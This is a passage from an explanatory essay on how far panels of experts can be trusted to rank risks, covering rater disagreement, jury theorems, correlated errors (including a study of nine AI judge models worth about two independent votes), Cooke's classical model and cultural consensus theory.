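| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
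| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Clear boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

Psychiatrist 3 was the strictest about empathy and boundaries but the most lenient about harm. A high harm score means less harm on the study's scale, although Jafari and colleagues interpret this psychiatrist's high scores to mean that he or she saw more harm than the others did. A simple correction for strictness would not help. Adding half a point to all of Psychiatrist 3's scores would bring the overall average close to Psychiatrist 1's but push the average for severity above 5, the top of the scale.

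The disagreement about boundaries was systematic. Psychiatrist 3 scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist 1 scored as 4. In interviews, Psychiatrist 3 explained that a high score required the AI to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist 1 was satisfied if the AI suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

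Jafari and colleagues argue that these are conflicting but defensible views of what AI should do, and that more training or discussion would not have resolved them. If so, an average of 3 for boundaries describes a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. But some of the gap may come from the wording of the scale. The description of a 4 includes a "clear role statement", and it is unclear whether advice to see a professional counts as one. Clarifying this in the instructions could have brought the scores much closer together, although the psychiatrists might still have disagreed about AI.

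### Ranking from the same fact sheets

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a ranking method to remove differences in information and definitions as far as possible. As Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, noted, most earlier exercises had not been set up to make risks easy to compare, and nobody had assessed whether the rankings were reproducible. The method works roughly as follows:

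1. The organisers choose the risks and a set of attributes, such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event and how well scientists understand the risk.
2. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same attributes in the same format.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks directly.
4. The organisers calculate a second ranking from how much each participant says the attributes matter, as in the example of expert A.
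5. Participants compare their two rankings, then discuss the risks and rank them as a group.
6. Each participant gives a final ranking, which may differ from the group's.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at a fictional middle school. The direct and calculated rankings matched reasonably well, for both individuals and groups. Different people's rankings were also similar. The average correlation between two participants rose from 0.59 initially to 0.86 after the group discussion.

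The managers often agreed on the ranking but not on which attributes mattered most. This is possible because some risks are worse than others in almost every way. When the town's expert A scored five hazards for deaths and disruption, flood scored higher than fire, cyberattack and power failure on both. Anyone who accepted A's scores would therefore rank flood above those three, whether they cared more about deaths or disruption.

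For one set of risks, which Morgan and colleagues describe as high-variance, the direct and calculated rankings matched less well, and people and groups differed more in their rankings. The average for a whole exercise can therefore hide a few risks that remain disputed. In their *2000 Progress Report* on the same research programme, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argued that decision-makers need a "thick description" alongside the ranking, which points out where participants disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

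Because the school was invented, all the managers had the same facts, and none had worked there or been blamed for an accident there. This made the test better controlled, but it also made agreement easier. Members of a real panel would bring their own records, experiences and departmental interests, so a council that used the method would probably see less agreement.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | What the experts judged | How they judged it | Result | What the design can reveal |
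|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Failures in the use of two antibiotics | Own lists, then three scores multiplied together | 17 of each team's 50 failures shared | Differences between teams, but not their cause |
| González-Moreno and colleagues | 57 non-native species | 11 protocols, with three levels or more | Mean coefficient of variation 40% | Effects of the protocol and of knowing the species |
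| Karanikas and Kaspers | 12 real airline events | Two possible outcomes and a risk level | Low to moderate agreement | Whether disagreement starts with the outcomes |
| Carvalho and Melo | Six factory hazards | Four matrices, each with five priority levels | Alpha 0–0.3 between analysts, 0.2–0.6 within | Differences between analysts and each analyst's inconsistency |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 AI-written replies | Eight scales with every level described | ICC 0.087–0.295 | Differences in strictness, overall and by factor |
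| Morgan and colleagues | Risks at an invented school | Rankings based on shared fact sheets | Average correlation 0.59, later 0.86 | Mismatches between rankings and stated priorities |

Fact sheets may produce more agreement than carefully worded scales, but the last two rows can't establish this because the studies used different coefficients. Calculated from the same full set of psychiatrists' ratings, alpha was 0.147, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269, and the ICC for the average of all three was 0.525.

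The choice of risks affects rank correlations as well as the ICC. Suppose two experts rank ten hazards. They agree on which five are the most serious, but their orders within the top five are unrelated, as are their orders within the bottom five. Spearman's rho will average 0.76 for all ten hazards. If they had ranked only the five serious ones, rho would have averaged 0, even though their knowledge would have been the same.

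Something similar may have lowered the psychiatrists' coefficients for harm. Their average harm scores were all close to 4 or above, so the replies probably didn't differ much in how harmful they were. The same three psychiatrists might have had a higher ICC on a batch that included more dangerous replies. The factory analysts judged only six hazards, so replacing one or two hazards could also have changed alpha considerably.

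Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. The species specialists applied several protocols to the same species, and the analysts applied four matrices to the same hazards, so differences between the methods are not due to a different choice of risks. A council that wants to know whether a new scoring form improves agreement should test the old and new forms on the same hazards, rather than compare its results with a published coefficient for antibiotics or mosquitoes.

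### Few studies ask the same experts twice

Of these six studies, only Carvalho and Melo's repeated the same task to measure the experts' own consistency. Five months after the first round, 39 of the 44 analysts assessed the six factory hazards again. Alpha between an analyst's first and second priority levels was 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the matrix, which is higher than the 0 to 0.3 between different analysts but still low. Five months later, some analysts would have advised the factory to tackle different hazards first.

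These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between analysts came from their own inconsistency. If chance disagreement was about the same in both comparisons, 1 − α is proportional to the observed disagreement, and the share due to inconsistency is

(1 − α within analysts)/(1 − α between analysts)

The midpoints of the ranges give (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.15), or about 70%. The ranges are wide, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The 70% estimate is close to the rough figure for the surgeons who judged the same cases twice, and far above the 8% for the town's experts.

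The risk managers in the Carnegie Mellon study also ranked the same risks more than once, but in between they saw their calculated rankings and talked to one another, so the changes in their rankings don't measure inconsistency alone.

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure each psychiatrist's consistency because each one rated each reply only once. They can still be fairly confident that Psychiatrist 3 had a stricter standard for boundaries, since that stricter standard showed in 332 of 360 replies. When disagreements are less regular, single ratings are not enough to determine the cause.

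It is also unclear whether the 40% variation among the species specialists came mostly from lasting differences between them or from inconsistency in each specialist's own answers. The researchers could learn something by asking the specialists for their reasons if the differences were lasting, but if inconsistency was the main source, many of those reasons would explain answers that the specialists might not give again. Each specialist assessed about four species on average, so having everyone reassess one species a few months later would have added about a quarter to the work and shown which source was larger.

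## How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

The value of a panel depends on how many members it has and how closely related their errors are. Some species in the European study had five assessors and others had eight. Eight assessments may be no more trustworthy than five if all eight specialists read the same paper and made the same mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking many people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, such as whether flood or power failure is the greater danger to a town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two assumptions:

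- Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above 50%.
- The voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is.

If both hold, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With 11 such voters the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

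When independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 11 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. In the 1978 study of causes of death, 20% of the students knew that stroke killed more Americans than accidents did. A majority of 11 students drawn at random from a large group like that would be right about 1% of the time. An organiser therefore needs some reason to think that experts are right more than half the time on the question at hand before adding more of them.

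Experts also differ in ability, and adding weaker ones can make a majority vote worse. If two experts who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, and all three judge independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops experts from copying one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. If one expert is right, the shared evidence was probably sound, so the others are more likely to be right too.

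One remedy is to consider cases with sound evidence separately from those with misleading evidence, since experts' votes may be independent within each group. But when the evidence is misleading, most experts will probably be wrong, which breaks Condorcet's first assumption. Suppose the evidence is sound in 75% of cases and misleading in the rest, and each expert is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it is misleading. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 11 is now right 71% of the time, slightly less than before. Even a panel of thousands could not do better than 75%, because a large panel is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

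Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that covers such situations. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones if experts face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence, but groups of any size remain fallible. In the example, the correlation between one expert being right and another being right is only 0.125, so even weak dependence can set a low limit on a large panel's accuracy.

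### The error of a panel's average

Many panels average scores instead of voting. Suppose *J* experts each estimate how many homes a flood would damage. Each estimate equals the true number, plus a bias *b* that all the experts share, plus an individual error. The individual errors have mean zero and variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ.

The panel's average is wrong by *b* plus the average of the individual errors. To find the variance of that average, the planner adds up the *J* variances and the *J*(*J* − 1) covariances, each of which is ρσ², and divides by *J*²:

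(*J*σ² + *J*(*J* − 1)ρσ²)/*J*² = σ²(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)/*J*

The expected squared error of the panel's average is therefore

*b*² + σ²(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)/*J*

The first term does not contain *J*, so adding experts never reduces the shared bias. The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but only as far as ρσ².

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The average of *n* experts with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the second term above gives the equivalent number of independent experts:

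*n* = *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

Twenty experts with an error correlation of 0.4 are worth 20/(1 + 19 × 0.4), or about 2.3 independent experts. As *J* grows, *n* approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than 2.5. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

The table shows this for the flood estimates, assuming a shared bias of 20 homes and a σ of 30 homes. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

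| Experts | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.4 | Equivalent number if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 homes | 36.1 homes | 1.0 |
| 5 | 24.1 homes | 29.5 homes | 1.9 |
| 20 | 21.1 homes | 28.1 homes | 2.3 |
| 100 | 20.2 homes | 27.7 homes | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20.0 homes | 27.6 homes | 2.5 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.4, going from 5 experts to 100 reduces the typical error by less than two homes. Finding experts whose errors are less correlated would help more. Five experts with an error correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8 independent ones, more than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.4.

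Correlated errors usually harm a ranking more than a uniform bias does, because a uniform bias leaves the order unchanged. If recent news leads most of the experts to overestimate epidemics and underestimate power failures, the order changes, and averaging their estimates removes little of the error.

### Correlated errors and correlated judgements

The ρ in Clemen and Winkler's formula is the correlation between experts' errors, which the planner cannot calculate without knowing the truth. The rankings show only correlations between judgements, and judgements can correlate simply because the experts are right.

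Two invented panels show how misleading the wrong correlation can be. On the first, the true seriousness of the hazards has a variance of 4, and each expert's errors have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anyone else's. On the second, the true seriousness has a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.75. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the correlation between two experts' scores is

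(variance of the truth + ρ × variance of the errors)/(variance of the truth + variance of the errors)

This is 0.8 for both panels, 4/5 for the first and (1 + 3)/5 for the second. But 20 experts on the first panel are worth 20 independent experts, while 20 on the second are worth 1.3. The first panel's average score would correlate with the truth at 0.99 and the second's at 0.50.

Both panels' scores have the same variance and covariance, so the planner could not use them to tell the panels apart. Adding more experts or using a better coefficient of agreement would not help. The planner needs other information, such as the true answers to some of the questions.

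### Why experts' judgements correlate

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, offer a model of where these correlations come from. Each expert forms a judgement by taking a weighted average of several clues, or cues, such as the results of medical tests, and then adds some random noise. If the clues are equally variable, every pair of clues has the same correlation *c*, and two experts are equally reliable and spread their weights equally widely, the correlation between their judgements is

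*r* = (*c* + (1 − *c*)*S*)/((*c* + (1 − *c*)*Q*)(1 + δ))

Each expert's weights add up to 1. *S* is the overlap between the two experts' weights, found by multiplying the weights they give each clue and adding up the products. *Q* is the sum of one expert's squared weights. The noise ratio δ is the variance of the expert's random noise divided by the variance of the weighted average.

Suppose there are eight clues, each pair correlated at 0.5, and δ is 1/9. One expert uses only the first four clues and another uses only the last four, both with equal weights. Then *S* is 0 and *Q* is 0.25, so the experts' judgements correlate at 0.72 even though they share no clues. If both used the same four clues, their judgements would correlate at 0.90. If the clues were uncorrelated, the correlation between judgements would be 0 for experts using different clues and still 0.90 for experts using the same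 ones.

Broomell and Budescu found that, in most realistic cases, the correlation between the clues mattered more than how similarly the experts weighted them. An organiser may therefore not get independent opinions by recruiting people with different priorities. If a neighbourhood's age, income and building quality are closely correlated, experts who look at different ones will reach much the same conclusion.

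Unreliability, by contrast, lowers the correlation. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual number of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at only 0.60 on average. Some of their disagreement may have come from inconsistency, which would make them look more independent without giving them any new information.

To test the model, Broomell and Budescu asked 16 players of fantasy baseball to judge the value of real players from four or five statistics. Each of four groups used a different set of statistics, and the participants judged 20 players twice so that the researchers could estimate δ. The model predicted the average correlation in each group to within 0.08. The observed correlations ranged from 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related to 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most closely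 related.

The baseball players' true values also make it possible to check how much of this agreement came from being right. Participants' judgements correlated with the true values at 0.66 on average. If accuracy were all they shared, two typical participants' judgements would have correlated with each other at about 0.66², or 0.44. The average correlation between participants was well above that in all four groups, so they probably shared errors too.

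Broomell and Budescu reach a similar conclusion with a weaker comparison. They compare the observed correlation with the lowest one mathematically possible, which is −0.13 for two people who each correlate with the truth at 0.66. The correlation would be that low only if the experts always erred in opposite directions, so even experts with unrelated errors would show much more agreement than this minimum.

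### When another expert helps

In 1978, the psychologist Robin Hogarth worked out how well a panel's average tracks the truth. If *v* is the experts' average correlation with the truth and *r* is their average correlation with one another, the correlation between the panel's average and the truth is

*R* = *v*√(*J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*))

The formula assumes that the experts' scores are equally spread out. Suppose two experts each correlate with the truth at 0.6 and with each other at 0.7, so that *R* is 0.65. The planner can add one of two others. The stronger candidate correlates with the truth at 0.7 and with both existing experts at 0.8, and would raise *R* to 0.69. The weaker candidate correlates with the truth at 0.5 but with both existing experts at 0.2, and would raise *R* to 0.75, so the planner should choose the weaker one.

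The same reasoning could justify keeping C on the town's panel even if C were somewhat less accurate than A or B. But C's disagreement alone is not enough, because someone who ranked hazards at random would also disagree with A and B. In Hogarth's formula, a new expert's low correlation with the others helps only if that expert also knows something about the truth.

The *Time* forecasters had an *r* of 0.60, so the average of all 13 forecasts should correlate with the truth about 26% more strongly than a typical individual's forecasts. The gain would be about 21% with five forecasters and 29% with an unlimited number.

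Hogarth's formula and Clemen and Winkler's have the same form, but Hogarth's *r* is a correlation between judgements and Clemen and Winkler's ρ is a correlation between errors. Broomell and Budescu describe the formulas as essentially equivalent, but putting the first invented panel's 0.8 into the wrong one would suggest that its 20 experts were worth 1.2 independent ones, when they are worth 20.

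### Checking errors against known answers

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have collected many studies in which experts answered both the questions of interest and others whose answers the researchers knew. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used the known answers to look for correlated errors. For each of these questions, they recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was too high or too low, then compared the patterns across experts.

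In a study for American and European authorities, eight experts estimated how released material disperses. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 questions with known answers. Given how often each expert was too high or too low, independent errors would have produced this result on fewer than one question on average. The experts' errors had an average correlation of about 0.55, which makes the eight worth roughly 1.6 independent experts. That figure is approximate because Kallen and Cooke used only the direction of each error, not its size. A panel of five property investment managers had a lower average correlation, 0.32.

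Kallen and Cooke tested 26 panels for independence and rejected it for 12, which they remarked was weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. They also noticed that panels asked more questions with known answers were more likely to fail the test. Of the 12 panels asked at least 15 such questions, 11 failed, compared with 1 of the other 14. Dependence may therefore also be common in the smaller studies but go undetected because they had too few questions.

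*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) later examined every study in the Delft database. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own answers. Where experts' judgements were correlated, statistical models that accounted for the correlation made better forecasts than models that did not.

Ignoring dependence mainly makes a panel look too certain. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, grouped experts who gave similar answers to the known-answer questions, so that a large group of like-minded experts would not dominate the result. Their model produced central estimates similar to those of the standard Delft method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on the known answers. Its uncertainty ranges were wider, statistically more accurate and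 less informative. Dependence may not fully explain the extra width, because the model also widened the ranges of experts who had been overconfident.

Allowing for dependence can also make a result more certain, if some experts' errors offset others'. In *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons*, Merrick, van Dorp and Singh studied eight Washington State ferry captains, who each estimated, for 60 pairs of situations, how much more likely a collision was in one than in the other. The correlations between captains ranged from −0.59 to 0.68. In one comparison, an analysis that assumed independence put a collision with a navy vessel at 4.4 to 7.0 times as likely as one with a tanker. Allowing for the correlations narrowed this range by about 45%, to between 4.4 and 5.8 times.

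Merrick and colleagues calculated these correlations from how far each captain's answers departed from a statistical model fitted to all eight captains' answers, not from errors in Clemen and Winkler's sense. If all eight exaggerated the danger from navy vessels, the exaggeration would have become part of the model, and the narrower range would have made the exaggerated estimate look more certain.

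### Nine AI judges and about two votes

AI developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and some use a panel of several models, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

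The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics that is the same as Clemen and Winkler's. It gives the nine models a worth of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The first five models alone were worth about 2.0, and no number of models with this correlation could be worth more than 2.6.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On the 319 pairs where the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, against an expected 0.02% for independent judges. Krippendorff's alpha for the panel was only 0.55, so even a panel with moderate agreement can have strongly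 correlated errors.

Choosing models from different developers did not solve the problem, because errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. On three other sets of questions, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

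Some of the shared "errors" may be legitimate differences of interpretation, because Kohli chose to include pairs that had divided the human annotators. But ambiguity does not explain most of the result, since the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and the errors of newer models may be more strongly or more weakly related.

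Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours the humans, because the correct answers came from the same pool of people and because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from that pool for each pair of sentences. Ten real people would have kept their own habits and misunderstandings from one pair to the next, and any that they shared could have made their errors more correlated.

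## How can a panel be tested when the true ranking is unknown?

A panel's rankings can't show whether its members share an error, so the planner needs other evidence. For example, the planner can check whether the experts' work has given them any chance to learn how serious the hazards are.

### Feedback and learnability

Wright and colleagues call a task learnable if people can use good data and models, or soon find out how their judgements turned out. Researchers have found good probability judgements among weather forecasters, bridge players and interest-rate forecasters, but poor ones among clinical psychologists and maize judges. An earlier review by two of Wright's group counted six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed badly. The reviewers concluded that experts do well only if the task is learnable and the questions resemble their daily work.

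Feedback helps only if people pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but their probability judgements about certain hands were no better than those of lay people. Feedback can also mislead when a forecast changes what people do. A waiter who expects a small tip may give poor service, get a small tip and feel vindicated. Similarly, if a town builds a wall because it fears floods, a decade without flooding in the town doesn't show whether the fear was justified.

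A single risk ranking can mix hazards that experts can learn to judge from experience with hazards that they can't. A fire officer sees many house fires, a few floods in a career and perhaps never a cyberattack that shuts down a town, so the officer's judgement of fires deserves more trust than their judgement of cyberattacks. Wright and colleagues suggest that people who assess major nuclear hazards may get no feedback, and that experts on such rare events may be no more accurate than the public.

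Without feedback or known answers, an organiser can still check whether an expert's probabilities are coherent, for example whether the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. But two studies by Wright and others found no relationship between coherence and accuracy. Like the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, a coherence check can expose careless experts but not those who are consistently wrong.

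### Cooke's classical model

A more direct approach is to test the experts on questions with known answers. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft. It works as follows:

1. The analyst collects test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them.
2. For every test question and every question of real interest, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who answers 10, 35 and 70 damaged homes sees a 5% chance of fewer than 10, an even chance of fewer than 35 and a 5% chance of more than 70.
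3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is how well the stated probabilities fit the true answers.
4. The analyst scores each expert's informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight.
6. The analyst uses the weights to combine the experts' probability distributions for the questions of real interest.

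Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are sound, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With *p*ᵢ for these expected shares and *s*ᵢ for the observed shares over *N* questions, the mismatch is

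*L* = 2*N*Σ*s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The accuracy score is the probability that an expert with sound probabilities would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two more invented experts, G and H, answer ten test questions. For G, five true answers fall in the second interval, four in the third and one above the 95th percentile. G's *L* is 1.5 and accuracy score is 0.68. For H, three fall below the 5th percentile, two in each middle interval and three above the 95th. Six of the ten answers therefore fall outside H's 5th-to-95th percentile range, when only one should. H's *L* is 15.0 and accuracy score is 0.0018.

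Informativeness compares an expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the whole plausible range:

*I* = Σ*p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of the range that interval *i* covers. If the range runs from 0 to 100 homes, G's answers of 10, 35 and 70 give an *I* of 0.25, while H's answers of 20, 30 and 40 give 1.16. If these values were typical of all ten questions, G's weight would be 0.68 × 0.25 = 0.17 and H's would be 0.0018 × 1.16 = 0.002. G would have about 99% of the total weight, despite giving much vaguer answers, because accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness scores.

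Analysts usually also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below it. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions, which can leave one expert with all the weight. With the most common version of the weights, this happened in 12 of the 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017).

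Combining experts' distributions and averaging their percentiles can give very different results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining the distributions keeps both of the original ranges.

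The model produces estimates of quantities, so a planner who wants a ranking would ask about something measurable, such as the number of deaths from each hazard over ten years, and put the results in order. This takes more work than pairwise comparisons, but pairwise comparisons do not show how uncertain the experts are, as Goossens and Cooke point out in *Expert judgement*. With distributions, the planner can see where the estimates for two hazards next to each other in the ranking overlap so much that their order means little.

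### Does weighting by performance help?

If analysts weight experts by their answers to a set of test questions, the weighted panel will tend to do well on those same questions. The fairest check would use the quantities analysts want to know, but they usually consult experts because nobody can observe those quantities. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest. With ten questions, they might set the weights on eight, compare the result with equal weights on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

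Colson and Cooke found that performance weights had a higher combined score (accuracy times informativeness) than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, accuracy scores averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, so a planner who mainly wants to avoid unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

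The gain from performance weighting was also modest for single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle estimates, as many panels do, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were. Weighting them by performance reduced the typical error by only about another 12%.

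Earlier researchers reached conflicting conclusions. In the first such test, the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, and performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been luck. Colson and Cooke consider this method unfair to performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the analyst then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to the same question. Cooke has an interest in the result, since he devised the model and co-wrote both favourable comparisons. But the program for the comparisons came from Justin Eggstaff, whose team had found a similar advantage in older studies.

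With few test questions, experts' weights can depend heavily on which questions the analyst chose. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

### Skill or luck

Performance weights make sense only if some experts really are better than others. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. These low scores could in principle reflect tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions rather than lasting differences between experts.

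Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were luck by shuffling their answers. For each test question, a computer randomly reassigned the experts' answers among the panel members, so each "scrambled" expert had a mixture of people's answers. If the differences were luck, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones. Shuffling spreads a poor expert's mistakes across the panel, and because accuracy scores fall steeply with each mistake, it can ruin the good experts' scores.

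The computer scrambled each panel 1,000 times. In 42 of 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than the typical scrambled panel's. A result at least this lopsided would happen by luck about once in five million tries. But Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the panels, the experts may have been equally good or equally bad.

Harkema (2022), in *Is every expert equal?*, a Delft bachelor's thesis that Cooke helped to examine, repeated the test on 50 studies using the best expert's combined score. The real best expert beat the typical scrambled one in 38 studies. When Harkema divided the studies by subject, the result was clear for science (18 of 21) but not for health (11 of 15) or policy (9 of 14). The real best expert still won more often than not in health and policy, and both groups were small, so these results don't show that experts in those fields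 are equally good. Harkema also found that the real best expert tended to stand out more when the panel's worst expert had a very low score. Performance weights may therefore work mainly by removing the influence of poor experts.

### Do the test questions resemble the risks?

The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better at test questions, but not that they are better at the questions of real interest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say one of the model's main assumptions is that performance on the test questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that the scores may have little validity if the test questions are unrepresentative.

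Hanea and Nane recommend questions from the same field whose answers will appear soon after the experts respond, such as vaccination rates in a forthcoming official report. The last resort is past data from a neighbouring field. In a study of a parasite that was new to one species of oyster, analysts had no direct data, so they asked experts about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the original species. Hanea and Nane also want test questions to have the same format as the real ones. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

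Goossens and Cooke argue that if a problem is suitable for experts, there must be related questions with measurable answers. For example, researchers can't practically measure how a toxic cloud spreads 50 kilometres from its source, but they can measure its spread at one kilometre. Goossens and Cooke suggest that if no related measurements exist, nobody has relevant scientific expertise.

This is a good argument for clouds, but test questions about the town's hazards would resemble the real ones less closely. The planner could ask about next winter's highest river level or next month's power cuts. The answers would show whether experts know the river and the grid and admit uncertainty, but would show less about who can judge a flood worse than any on record. Small past cyber incidents may be poor substitutes for an attack that disables the town, because a determined attacker chooses when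 and where to strike. The planner could still use the scores to identify badly overconfident experts, but should be wary of giving one person nearly all the weight.

### Inferring competence from agreement

In 1986, the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder set out cultural consensus theory, which estimates how much each person knows without needing the correct answers. It uses how often people give the same answers, assuming that people who know the truth will agree and people who are guessing will not.

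In the version for questions with two possible answers, each expert has a competence *D*, the probability of knowing the answer. An expert who doesn't know guesses, and is right half the time. If two experts both know, which has a probability of *D*₁*D*₂, they must match. Otherwise at least one is guessing, and they match half the time. Their expected rate of matching answers is therefore

*m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2

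which rearranges to *D*₁*D*₂ = 2*m* − 1. If two equally competent experts match on 82% of questions, *D*² is 0.64 and *D* is 0.8. Each knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so each is right 90% of the time.

With three experts, the analyst can estimate unequal competences. If *c* stands for 2*m* − 1 for each pair, then

*D*A² = *c*AB*c*AC/*c*BC

A, B and C's first rankings of the town's hazards each contain ten pairwise judgements. These judgements are not independent, so this example only illustrates the method. A and B agree on eight, and C agrees with each of them on three, so *c* is 0.6 for A and B and −0.4 for the other two pairs. The formula gives A and B a competence of 0.77 each, which means they are right 89% of the time. It gives C a competence of −0.52, which means C is right 24% of the time, worse than guessing.

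But the matches would be the same if every competence had the opposite sign. C would then be right 76% of the time, and A and B only 11%. The data fit both solutions equally well, so analysts choose between them by assuming that most people are competent.

The inference fails in the same way when people have learned the same error. On questions like the one about strokes and accidents, which 80% of the students in the 1978 study got wrong, two students would give the same answer 68% of the time. From that rate, the theory would estimate their competence at 0.6, which implies that they were right 80% of the time, when they were right only 20% of the time. The theory assumes that experts' answers are related only through the truth, and a shared textbook or exposure to the same heavy news coverage breaks that assumption.

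Anthropologists have less reason to worry about this. If they want to know which illnesses villagers regard as contagious, the correct answer is whatever the villagers generally believe. But whether a river will flood does not depend on what people believe.

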